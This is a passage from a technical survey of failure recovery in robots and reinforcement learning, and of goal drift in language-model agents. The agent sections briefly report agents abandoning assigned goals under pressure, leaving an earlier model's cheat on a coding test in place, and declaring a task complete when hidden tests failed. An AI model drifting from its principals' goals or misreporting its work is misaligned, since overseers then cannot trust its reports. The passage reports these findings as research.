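Returning to familiar states does not help if they have become dangerous, as when a drone's usual landing site is on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for a refuge instead. FORTRESS does the slow work in advance, during normal flight. A vision-language model picks out possible refuges in the camera images, such as empty flat roofs, and a reasoning model lists general dangers, such as being near people or high temperatures.

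The system then compares embeddings of these dangers with embeddings of scenes that the robot has handled safely. For each danger, it sets a distance threshold that most of the safe scenes exceed, and it treats any new scene closer to the danger than that as unsafe. A walking robot on a building site could therefore accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one, without ever having seen an accident. As with other conformal thresholds, the calibration does not limit how many dangers the system misses.

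When a separate monitor raises an alarm, a planner solves a reach-avoid problem. It looks for a path to a refuge and tries to make the path's most dangerous point, across all the listed dangers, as safe as possible. If no path is safe enough, it tries another refuge. On the drone's hardware, finding refuges took about 6 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, but checking a scene took 0.01 seconds and planning took 1.3 seconds. Running the language models only after the alarm would have used up most of the drone's time to react.

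In tests that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe scenes, the best embedding model was 97% accurate for boats, 90% for road vehicles and 90% for a real walking robot. The best of three language models that judged each scene directly scored 83%, 86% and 87%. But a different embedding model did best in each test, and the one that scored 97% for boats scored only 73% for the walking robot. An engineer needs labelled examples of danger to choose the right model, and these are scarce for dangers that nobody has encountered.

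Like the car in the dead-end alley, a drone waiting on a roof is safe but has not necessarily recovered.

### Demonstrating corrections

Engineers can also train the task policy itself to correct errors, instead of adding a second policy. DAgger did this in 2010 by training the policy on the actions an expert would take in the states the policy reached. Most current robot policies still learn mainly from successful demonstrations, and engineers add short demonstrations of corrections, recorded after a person steps in or after engineers deliberately disturb the robot. The main choice is which errors the corrections should cover.

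In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take the errors from the policy's own failures. They run the policy 100 times and, at each stage that fails, measure how far the gripper was from the object or the object from its target. They fit probability distributions to these deviations, draw new ones and let physics determine what happens next. A motion planner in simulation, or a person on the real robot, then demonstrates the correction.

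Researchers compared realistic errors with errors drawn uniformly from the same range, using the same number of corrective demonstrations for each. The policy was π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Its average success rate over five tasks was 56.6% with realistic errors and 44.4% with uniform ones. The corresponding rates for a related model, π0-FAST, were 24.6% and 15.8%.

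The other half of CARE determines when to correct. A language model divides the task into stages in advance. When the gripper closes or opens, a monitor checks the 3D positions of the gripper, object and target, and if something is out of place, it instructs the policy to adjust or to repeat the stage. On a different set of five tasks, π0 alone succeeded in 31.6% of runs. The monitor and its instructions raised this to 35.8%, corrective demonstrations to 40.8%, and the two together to 54.8%. The combined gain far exceeds the sum of the separate gains, presumably because learning to regrasp and being told when to do so are each of little use without the other.

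On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, CARE raised π0's success rate from 30.8% to 50.0%. An earlier method called FailSafe, which trains on randomly disturbed states, reached 36.3%.

### How current robot policies recover

Higher task success does not prove better recovery, because a policy can also improve by making fewer errors. A direct test of recovery has to start after something has gone wrong. Lan et al. (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, did this by starting trained agents in states that other agents had reached. When agents were also restarted from states they had visited earlier in training, failures in this test fell by more than two-thirds in most settings.

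Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, apply the idea to current robot policies. They take a run that went wrong, mark the point where the error became lasting, and replay the recorded actions in a simulator up to that point. A policy then takes over, with no memory of the earlier steps and the full time limit to finish the original task. The table gives success rates for six policies on 200 such scenarios in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

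| Policy | From normal starts | After a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |

UnifoLM, the best policy from normal starts, recovered in less than half of the scenarios, well behind π0.5. Its drop of 51 points shows that a nearly perfect score from normal starts is weak evidence of how a policy will perform after a disturbance. The drop does not predict UnifoLM's performance in ordinary use, because UnifoLM rarely gets into the states tested by itself.

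Robustness to altered scenes also does not predict recovery. Fast-WAM recovered slightly more often than Cosmos-Policy, even though it scored 51.5% to Cosmos-Policy's 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark, which changes conditions such as lighting, camera position and object layout before the robot starts.

The same error can be easy to correct at one stage of a task and hard at another. In RoboTwin, a simulator of tasks for two-armed robots, the policy LingBot-VA recovered from a wrong gripper or object position in 86% of cases while approaching an object, but in only 22% while placing one. Recovery is harder during placement because the robot has to correct the object's position while holding it, whereas during the approach it can just aim again.

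### How the choice of scenarios shapes the results

All the RoboTwin scenarios come from the failed runs of four policies. When Li, Zhao and colleagues returned each policy to states from its own failed runs, it recovered in 15% to 20% of cases. The best of the other policies recovered in 58% to 70% of cases from the same states.

Part of this gap comes from how the test states were selected. If two policies could each recover from half of all deviations, but from opposite halves, they would be equally good overall. Yet on states collected from one policy's failures, that policy would score zero and the other would score 100%. The researchers also discarded any point from which the original policy later got back on course, so the sample excluded its successful recoveries.

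The higher figures are partly due to taking the best of five other policies in each case. Averaging all five gives 45% to 56%, which is still far above 20%. The way scenarios were filtered also favors the other policies. Four policies tried each candidate scenario five times, and the researchers kept it only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. If a state's own policy failed every time, the state was therefore kept only if the other three succeeded at least twice in total.

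The figures are still informative about deployed robots, because most of the failures a deployed robot encounters are caused by its own policy. A stuck policy seldom succeeds by trying again, but the state is usually recoverable, since another policy can often complete the task from there. However, the benchmark cannot show what share of all deviations is recoverable, because the filter removed states from which almost no attempt succeeded and the researchers also excluded irreversible damage.

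The choice of scenarios also affects the rankings. The two lowest scorers in RoboTwin, π0.5 and SmolVLA, supplied 139 of the 200 scenarios. When the scenarios from its own failures are excluded, SmolVLA's recovery rate rises from 33% to 44%. LingBot-VA, which ranked first with 59.5%, supplied none of the scenarios.

In LIBERO, only 42 of the 200 scenarios come from ordinary failures. Random noise added to the robot's actions produced 127, and people steered the robot into the other 31. On the 42 ordinary failures, Cosmos-Policy scored highest at 70.5%, and π0.5 scored 58.1%. Cosmos-Policy had an advantage here too, because it had produced none of those failures itself.

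### Going back or correcting from where the robot is

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested two remedies on π0.5 in LIBERO. Reversion starts the policy 30 steps before the marked point, when less has gone wrong. Correction leaves the robot where it is and gives control for 30 steps to a second network, trained on other policies' successes in scenarios where π0.5 usually failed. In another version of each remedy, a monitor determines when to intervene, using a small vision-language model trained to recognise deviations.

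| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 64.4% |
| Correction | 71.2% |
| Reversion | 74.0% |
| Correction with monitor | 75.5% |
| Reversion with monitor | 77.0% |

For comparison, a person who took control at the marked point completed 82% of a sample of 50 scenarios. Reversion did slightly better than correction, but it relies on the simulator to restore the whole scene, including anything the robot has knocked over. A physical robot can retrace its arm's movements, but doing so won't put a fallen object back. Correction doesn't rely on the simulator to restore the scene, so its smaller gain is more relevant to real robots.

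Xiao and colleagues found a much larger advantage for correction. On three simulated tasks, π0 succeeded in 39.7% of runs on its own, 45.7% when the system returned to the end of the previous stage after an error, and 64.0% with CARE. This comparison favours CARE because its policy had trained on corrective demonstrations and the policy used for returning had not.

They also built a recovery benchmark, FSR-Bench, with 36 kinds of failure in five two-armed tasks. Each run starts in a failed state and succeeds if the robot corrects that failure, whether or not it could finish the task. All policies trained on the same corrective demonstrations, with errors drawn uniformly, while the test errors followed the pattern of real policy failures. The comparison therefore isolates CARE's monitor and instructions from its method of collecting data.

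CARE raised π0's recovery rate from 38.8% to 57.2% on failures that usually need one correction, such as a missed grasp. On failures that need several steps or both arms, such as a toppled object or another object in the target's place, the rate rose only from 15.8% to 21.2%. The other two policies tested stayed below 11% on these harder failures, even with CARE.

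## What does reinforcement learning without resets show about undoing actions?

In most reinforcement learning, a simulator or a person puts everything back to the start after each episode, or attempt at a task. Because of this hard reset, the agent never has to get out of a bad state by itself, so it has no reason to learn how. Resets typically come every 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot means every few seconds or minutes.

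In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) used an ordinary algorithm to train a simulated cheetah to run and a simulated fish to swim to a target, with up to 200,000 steps between resets. Both did much worse as resets became rarer. The cheetah did worse because the algorithm estimates each state's value from the value of the next, and these estimates became unstable when the chain grew very long. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps largely fixed the problem for the cheetah but not for the fish. The cheetah can keep improving its gait on an endless plain, but once the fish reaches its target, it has to move away before it can practise again.

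### Keeping a way home

Many exploration algorithms assume that an environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. In such an environment the agent can eventually undo every mistake. A crashed helicopter shows how easily the assumption fails. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned it into a safety requirement. They imagine that an operator may recall the agent at a random moment. A policy is δ-safe if at least one return policy satisfies

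P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

where the probability takes in everything the agent does not know about its environment.

The definition applies to whole policies because the same action can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one. Suppose a rover has a 1% chance of getting trapped each time it crosses a slope. A policy that crosses twice, out and back, gives the rover a 98% chance of getting home, but one that crosses a hundred times gives it only a 37% chance.

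The agent must also be able to find the way back. A state can be in the recoverable set even if the agent doesn't know which actions lead back from it. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, one of two routes leads back, but each is equally likely to be the right one and the agent cannot tell which is. If a wrong choice is final, the agent has a 50% chance of returning.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. They evaluate this condition on the average of the environments the agent considers possible and subtract a penalty for each move whose outcome is uncertain.

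They tested this in simulation on a map of two square kilometres of Mars, where a rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. A rover that ignored safety soon got stuck in a crater. With δ at 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain, and with δ at 0.70 it learned eleven times as much, measured by the reduction in uncertainty. Caution improved exploration because a trapped rover can't discover anything more. Planning with the average map but without the penalty did as badly as ignoring safety, even with δ at 0.98.

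The calculation took 5 to 11 seconds per step on a grid of 5,000 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, but it too works only with a finite set of states.

### Learning to undo the task

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, extended the idea to continuous motion by having the agent learn how to get back to the start instead of planning it. Their agent alternates between two policies. The forward policy earns the task reward, and the reset policy earns a reward for reaching states like those at the start, such as standing upright.

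The reset policy's value function also limits what the forward policy may do. Before the agent takes an action a in state s, the program checks whether

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If the condition fails, the program cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. This is called an early abort. When a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, then ignoring discounting, Q_reset is the probability that the agent will get back. Recovery RL switches policies similarly, but it does so when the risk of failure is high rather than when the chance of return is low.

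The states with at least one permitted action form a learned estimate of the recoverable set, here the states from which the agent can return to a starting state. This estimated set tends to grow during training as the reset policy improves. In one experiment, the reset policy learned to insert a peg into a hole and the forward policy learned to pull it out. Training started with the peg in the hole. As insertion improved, the early aborts happened further from the hole, so the reset policy had to start from gradually harder positions. An agent that practised only insertion, with a hard reset after every attempt, never learned the task.

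Undoing a task is useful even where nothing can go wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent with only a forward policy to catch a ball in a cup. Once it had caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by holding it there, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup. An agent with a second policy for undoing the task did learn this, without any hard resets.

Three further tests included states with no way back:

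- In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.
- A robot arm that could knock a puck out of its own reach learned to push it to a target with half as many hard resets as ordinary training, though somewhat more slowly.
- A simulated cheetah on a clifftop needed about a tenth as many hard resets as usual and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck after jumping off.

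The value function is unreliable in states the agent has not visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of value functions. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many hard resets. Using an ensemble requires choosing how many members must predict a failed return before the program aborts. In the gridworld, the agent could not solve the task at high thresholds if one member's prediction, or the average prediction, was enough to trigger an abort. It explored efficiently only when all members had to agree. An agent that avoids every state it is unsure about never gets the experience it needs to learn whether it can return from those states. In the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

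Early aborts cannot prevent every mistake, so the program also needs to detect when the agent is stuck. It requests a hard reset after N failed attempts to return. This test is approximate, because an unskilled reset policy can fail N times in a state from which a better one would return. A larger N reduces these false alarms but makes a stuck agent wait longer for a reset. On the pushing task, setting N to 1 led to 64% fewer hard resets than ordinary training. Raising N to 4 reduced the remaining resets by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by less than 25%.

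### Which states to return to

The starting state may not be the best state to return to. In *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022) propose MEDAL, a method whose reset policy aims for any state that appears in a few demonstrations of the task. Some of these states are close to the goal, so the forward policy gets easy attempts as well as hard ones. The agent thus practises returning to a small region where its training applies.

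A classifier C estimates the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the reset policy's own recent experience. The reset policy's reward is

r(s) = −log(1 − C(s))

The policy receives a reward of 2.3 for reaching a state that the classifier gives a 90% chance of being from the demonstrations, and 0.1 for reaching one with a 10% chance. The classifier and the policy train against each other until, ideally, the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's states from those in the demonstrations.

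Sharma, Ahmad and Finn tested MEDAL on EARL, the benchmark Sharma, Xu and colleagues built for learning with few resets. The table gives average scores over five training runs, as a percentage of the maximum. All methods received demonstrations, and all except the last had hundreds of thousands of steps between hard resets.

| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
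| Forward policy only | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Return to the start | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Return to unfamiliar states | 96% | 54% | 0% |
| Return to gradually harder states | 98% | 94% | 0% |
| MEDAL | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Forward policy with frequent resets | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Learning to undo the task works nearly as well as a hard reset for the mug and the door, and the robot can always reopen a door. The peg is harder because the robot can push it into places where it is hard to retrieve. Even MEDAL scored less than half as much on the peg task as the method with frequent resets.

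Practising without frequent resets can also widen the range of states where a policy's training applies. Sharma, Xu and colleagues tested policies trained to move the mug by starting them from states spread evenly across the task. The score fell by 37.4% for the policy trained with frequent resets, by 14.3% for the one that had practised returning to the start, and by 2% for the one that had practised from gradually harder states. The result comes from one task, but it supports the idea that frequent resets leave policies fragile.

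### Recovering within a single attempt

Reset policies take millions of steps of practice to develop, and a deployed agent may not have that many. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) therefore gave agents a single attempt at a task under conditions that differed from their training. Each agent could keep learning for up to 200,000 steps, but nobody would reset it.

Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning from the trained policy often failed because the learned values were wrong in unfamiliar states. When the value function overestimated one of those states, the policy moved towards it, and the agent could drift for the rest of the trial. Chen, Sharma and colleagues instead added a reward, like MEDAL's, for reaching states that resemble earlier experience. Their method, QWALE, weights each earlier state in proportion to e^Q, where Q is its estimated value on a scale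 from 0 to 1. A state valued at 1 therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as one valued at 0, so the reward draws the agent towards the goal as well as back to familiar states.

The table shows how many of ten runs completed each task.

| What was new | Continued ordinary learning | Reward for familiar states | QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in a new position | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Strong sideways wind | 1 | 5 | 8 |
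| Hurdles in a runner's path | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Two kitchen tasks in a row | 6 | 6 | 8 |

With ten runs per task, the smaller differences could be chance, but the wind result is striking. QWALE needed only 1,700 steps in the median run. Returning to a familiar state does not stop the wind, but QWALE could still succeed because the agent kept learning after it returned.

These results assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Chen, Sharma and colleagues modified the simulated runner so that it could get up after flipping over.

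### Predicting states with no way back

Practice can teach an agent to return from a state only if return is possible. To avoid irreversible states, the agent has to recognise the danger before it acts, but Eysenbach and colleagues concede that their agent cannot learn to avoid such a state until it has been in that state or a similar one. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) try to make the agent learn as much as possible from each such mistake. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, penalises the agent for entering them, and calls a person when the classifier indicates that the agent is stuck.

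The classifier needs labelled examples, but a person does not have to label every step. Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck, so a recording changes from recoverable to stuck at most once. The program therefore has the person label the middle step, then the middle step of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A recording of 100,000 steps needs about 17 labels.

Entering an irreversible state receives the fixed value

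(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward the task can give, ε is a positive constant and γ is the discount factor. This is what the agent would get by earning slightly less than the worst reward for ever. It is lower than the value of any action that keeps a return possible, at least for one more step.

On EARL's mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed 80 and 124 hard resets, or about one every 25,000 steps. Leave no Trace needed many more. PAINT also required 1,021 and 2,083 labels, which Leave no Trace does not use. In a maze, the classifier marked everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places from which the agent could easily return. This helped the agent learn the maze by keeping it on the route, but the classifier's output would poorly represent the recoverable set for an agent pushed off course. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible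 states first appear late in training, the classifier may miss them, and the agent may get stuck without requesting help.

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues train a network, without labels, to put pairs of events from the agent's experience in chronological order. If a vase is always intact first and broken later, the network learns the order easily, which suggests that the change is irreversible. The order is unpredictable for a door that is sometimes open first and sometimes closed first, so that change is probably reversible. But the signal depends on what the agent has done. If it has opened many doors and never closed one, opening a door would seem as irreversible as breaking a vase.

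Xie and colleagues used this method to decide when to request resets, and found that it needed far more resets than PAINT. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points to two other weaknesses. The network compares only events within a fixed time window, so it can miss a return that takes longer. It also uses a single threshold for all actions, which may suit one part of an environment but not another. The paper instead proposes estimating reversibility from the agent's experience over an adjustable number of steps.

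### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

A robot can break a vase and then return to its starting position. Whether it has also returned to its starting state depends on how much of the world the designer includes in the state. If the state includes the vases, the robot can never return to the start after breaking one. A penalty for being unable to return is then already at its maximum, so it does nothing to protect the other vases.

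Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, solve this by counting how many states an action puts out of reach. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. The penalty in state x, compared with a baseline state b, is

d(x; b) = average over all states y of max{ R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0 }

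In a room where the only things that can change are two vases, each intact or broken, there are four possible states, all reachable from the start. Breaking one vase makes two of the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable and raises the penalty to 0.75, so the second vase adds less than the first. The agent subtracts a multiple of the penalty from its task reward, so it can still break eggs when asked for an omelette.

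The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a simulated restaurant took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it was irreversible. A natural alternative is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. With that baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

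Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and follow both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects. An agent with this version of the penalty avoided both behaviours. It also pushed a box to where it could still be moved, whereas an agent with the simpler penalty pushed it into a corner.

These were tiny gridworlds, and the exact method compares every pair of states, which is impractical for anything larger. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it would be disastrous. On a winding road, a car that does nothing crashes, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

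### Resets on current robots

Learning with few resets is still difficult in 2026. The benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies an environment's reversibility to measure the point at which learning without resets fails. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that even EARL keeps occasional hard resets, so EARL's results don't show how agents would learn with none.

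*CRONOS* (2026) finds that vision-language-action models also learn less efficiently when hard resets of the scene are rarer. Part of the problem is that these models learned from demonstrations that begin with the arm in similar poses, but without resets the arm starts each attempt wherever the last one ended. Moving only the arm back, which a motion planner can do without human help, raised the success rate of one model, SpatialVLA, by 25 percentage points with scene resets every 320 steps and by 10 points with resets every 2,560. The gain may be smaller at the longer interval because displaced objects, which the planner does not put back, become the larger problem.

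Work on real robots has begun to rely less on reset policies learned by trial and error. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to run the practice loop, and cites an earlier system, Robot-Trains-Robot, in which a second robot resets a humanoid and keeps it safe while it learns. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents write the reset routine as a program. For a robot learning to plug a graphics card into a motherboard, the program finds the card and the slot in the camera images, grips the card, checks the grip by measuring torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. It detects and retries failed steps. The program undoes a successful insertion, but a person would still have to replace a card with a snapped connector.

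## How do language-model agents drift out of familiar conditions during a task?

An engineer can estimate how densely a robot arm's training data cover a given gripper position, but a language model learns from so much text that nobody can describe its trained region this way. Checking whether a context is new doesn't help either. A long-running agent may have 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in its context. That exact sequence almost certainly appears nowhere in the training data, yet most such contexts cause no trouble.

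Language models compute a probability for any text, similar to the density estimates that roboticists use, but a high probability doesn't mean the text is good. If the context already contains twenty wrong sums, another wrong sum may be a likely continuation.

Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of drift, such as falling performance on tasks the model can otherwise do, departures from a stated goal, or unusual activations inside the network, which can also reveal changes in the model's persona. Each of these signs can mislead. For example, performance also falls when a task gets harder, and an agent can abandon its goal even in a familiar situation. The most informative experiments keep the task the same and change only what came before it.

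### Drift from a stated goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a fund in a simulated stock market. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then argued for a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered a change. The drift score is

drift = max{ φ_b − φ_e, 0 }

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, in a baseline run without pressure (b) and in the test run (e). If the agent invested 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

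All four tested models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores after 30 trading quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal almost eliminated the drift.

That instruction was not enough when the agent had to change its earlier behaviour. In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, with more than 90,000 tokens in its context. Agents drifted more often by failing to sell unsuitable stocks than by buying new ones.

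Arike and colleagues then tested whether the context's length or its content caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, most drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's with random strings, drift increased with the number of such examples. This suggests agents copy the pattern of their earlier turns, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

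Drift can also occur without outside pressure. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe it as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal. In their example, an agent's first search about a film identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent then runs three more searches about the film. For coding agents, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies accumulated context as one likely factor, along with adversarial pressure and how well the instruction fits the model's values.

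### Taking over a run that has drifted

Newer models largely resist direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-market test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found essentially no drift over 30 quarters. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters, and continued it for ten more. The new model inherited the messages, the portfolio and the original instruction to maximise profit.

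This is the equivalent of shoving a robot. The experimenters put the agent in a state it would not have reached by itself, then watch whether it returns. They also needed a score that could fall back to zero, so they measured the current state of the fund instead of adding up past investments:

d = 0.5 − 0.5 (A − M) / B

Here A is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M the money in stocks that conflict with it, and B the total budget. A fund entirely in the right stocks scores 0, and one entirely in the wrong stocks scores 1.

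Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure in their own runs, but after the takeover they adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that used thinking (writing out their reasoning before acting) did better, but the thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

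Recovery was harder when the inherited run included a change of goal. GPT-4o mini was supposed to switch from cutting emissions to making profit, and the new model replaced it ten quarters after that point. When the emissions phase had lasted 16 quarters, GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached a score of zero within ten quarters, but when it had lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, even though their instructions covered the whole budget. They stopped moving away from the goal but did not return to it. Control theory makes the same distinction between staying in a set and returning to it.

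An agent's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the original instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with thinking usually switched to lowering emissions.

Models' general tendency to follow system instructions did not explain which models recovered. When a user's message directly contradicted those instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the instructions more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift.

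The results also depend on the environment. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to go by medical need instead. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over a run that had drifted under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. It may also help that one new ordering can correct the whole queue, while correcting a fund takes many trades. Both environments offered only two goals, and the pressure test in the stock market started from a single GPT-4o mini run.

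In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had five leading models of late 2026 take over sessions in which a weaker model had, for example, cheated on a coding test or written a false record. The models passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Takeover scores ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon. In most of the failed coding sessions, the earlier cheat was still in the final code. This shows that inherited faults persist, but not that the new models adopted a goal of cheating, since leaving a cheat in place is different from cheating again.

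Faults in an agent's environment can also make it fail, even when its context is fresh. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, gave five coding agents the original request and the files left by an earlier agent, but none of its messages. The earlier agent had declared the task complete, although its work still failed hidden tests. Compared with a clean start on the same tasks, success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on one benchmark and by 20.6 to 34.9 on another.

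### Tasks that arrive in pieces

A model can also drift during an ordinary conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that has not yet been told about the melting may answer three hours. The right answer is five, because the boy gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

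Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the model received an instruction in fragments over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the fragments together in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Over repeated runs of the same instruction, the best results fell by 16%, but the gap between the best and worst results more than doubled.

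The clearest evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance comes from a test in which the user restated every fragment in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, up from 59.1% without the restatement. It scored 90.9% when it received the list of fragments without any earlier conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so most of the 14-point difference probably comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on those answers.

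Other researchers have found similar effects. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports performance drops of at least 31% on maths problems delivered in pieces, and a training method that recovers 75% to 100% of the gap. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds a performance loss on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model can retrieve documents. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) finds that in eight-turn conversations with older models, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had worked, and later turns rarely restored it.

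A newer study, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), shows where the problem has shrunk. It distinguishes three ways a request can develop. The user can add a detail, change one, or move on to a related task. The table gives GPT 5.5's accuracy when each kind of change occurred twice. The database task was to write SQL queries.

| Conversation | Maths | Databases | Web search | Coding |
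|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details added | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details changed | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three kinds of change | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Adding details gradually now reduces performance only slightly in maths and database tasks. The comparison with 2025 is inexact because Laban and colleagues split most instructions more finely, but they found that even two fragments made GPT-4o unreliable. Performance in web search still drops sharply when details arrive late. In maths and database tasks, switching tasks reduces performance more than adding details does, probably because the model has to discard part of what it has read as well as add to it. Small differences in the coding column mean little because it covers only 50 tasks.

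After task switches, reminders restating the user's exact current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on databases from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved when it received the request all at once.

### Errors that lead to more errors

If a model gets each step right with a fixed probability p and never corrects a mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps without error. That gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed that p is not fixed, because a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They call this self-conditioning.

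Their task required no planning. The context contained a dictionary that gave a number for each word. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The experimenters rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

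The largest models without thinking were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Making models larger did not remove this effect, but thinking did. Qwen3 models with thinking were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate, even when every previous answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete tasks rather than continue a text's pattern. Alternatively, each turn may be more independent because the system removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers.

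In tests by Laban and colleagues, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others when requests arrived in pieces. Their answers were a third longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions, which a model could later mistake for the user's requirements.

An error can also persist without multiplying. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, number each record in a long list. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval secretly raised one of its past counts by ten, the model was still counting ten too high 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs, because it worked out each count from the last one and nothing corrected the error. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model corrected itself within two steps in every run.

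### Comparison with compounding error in robots

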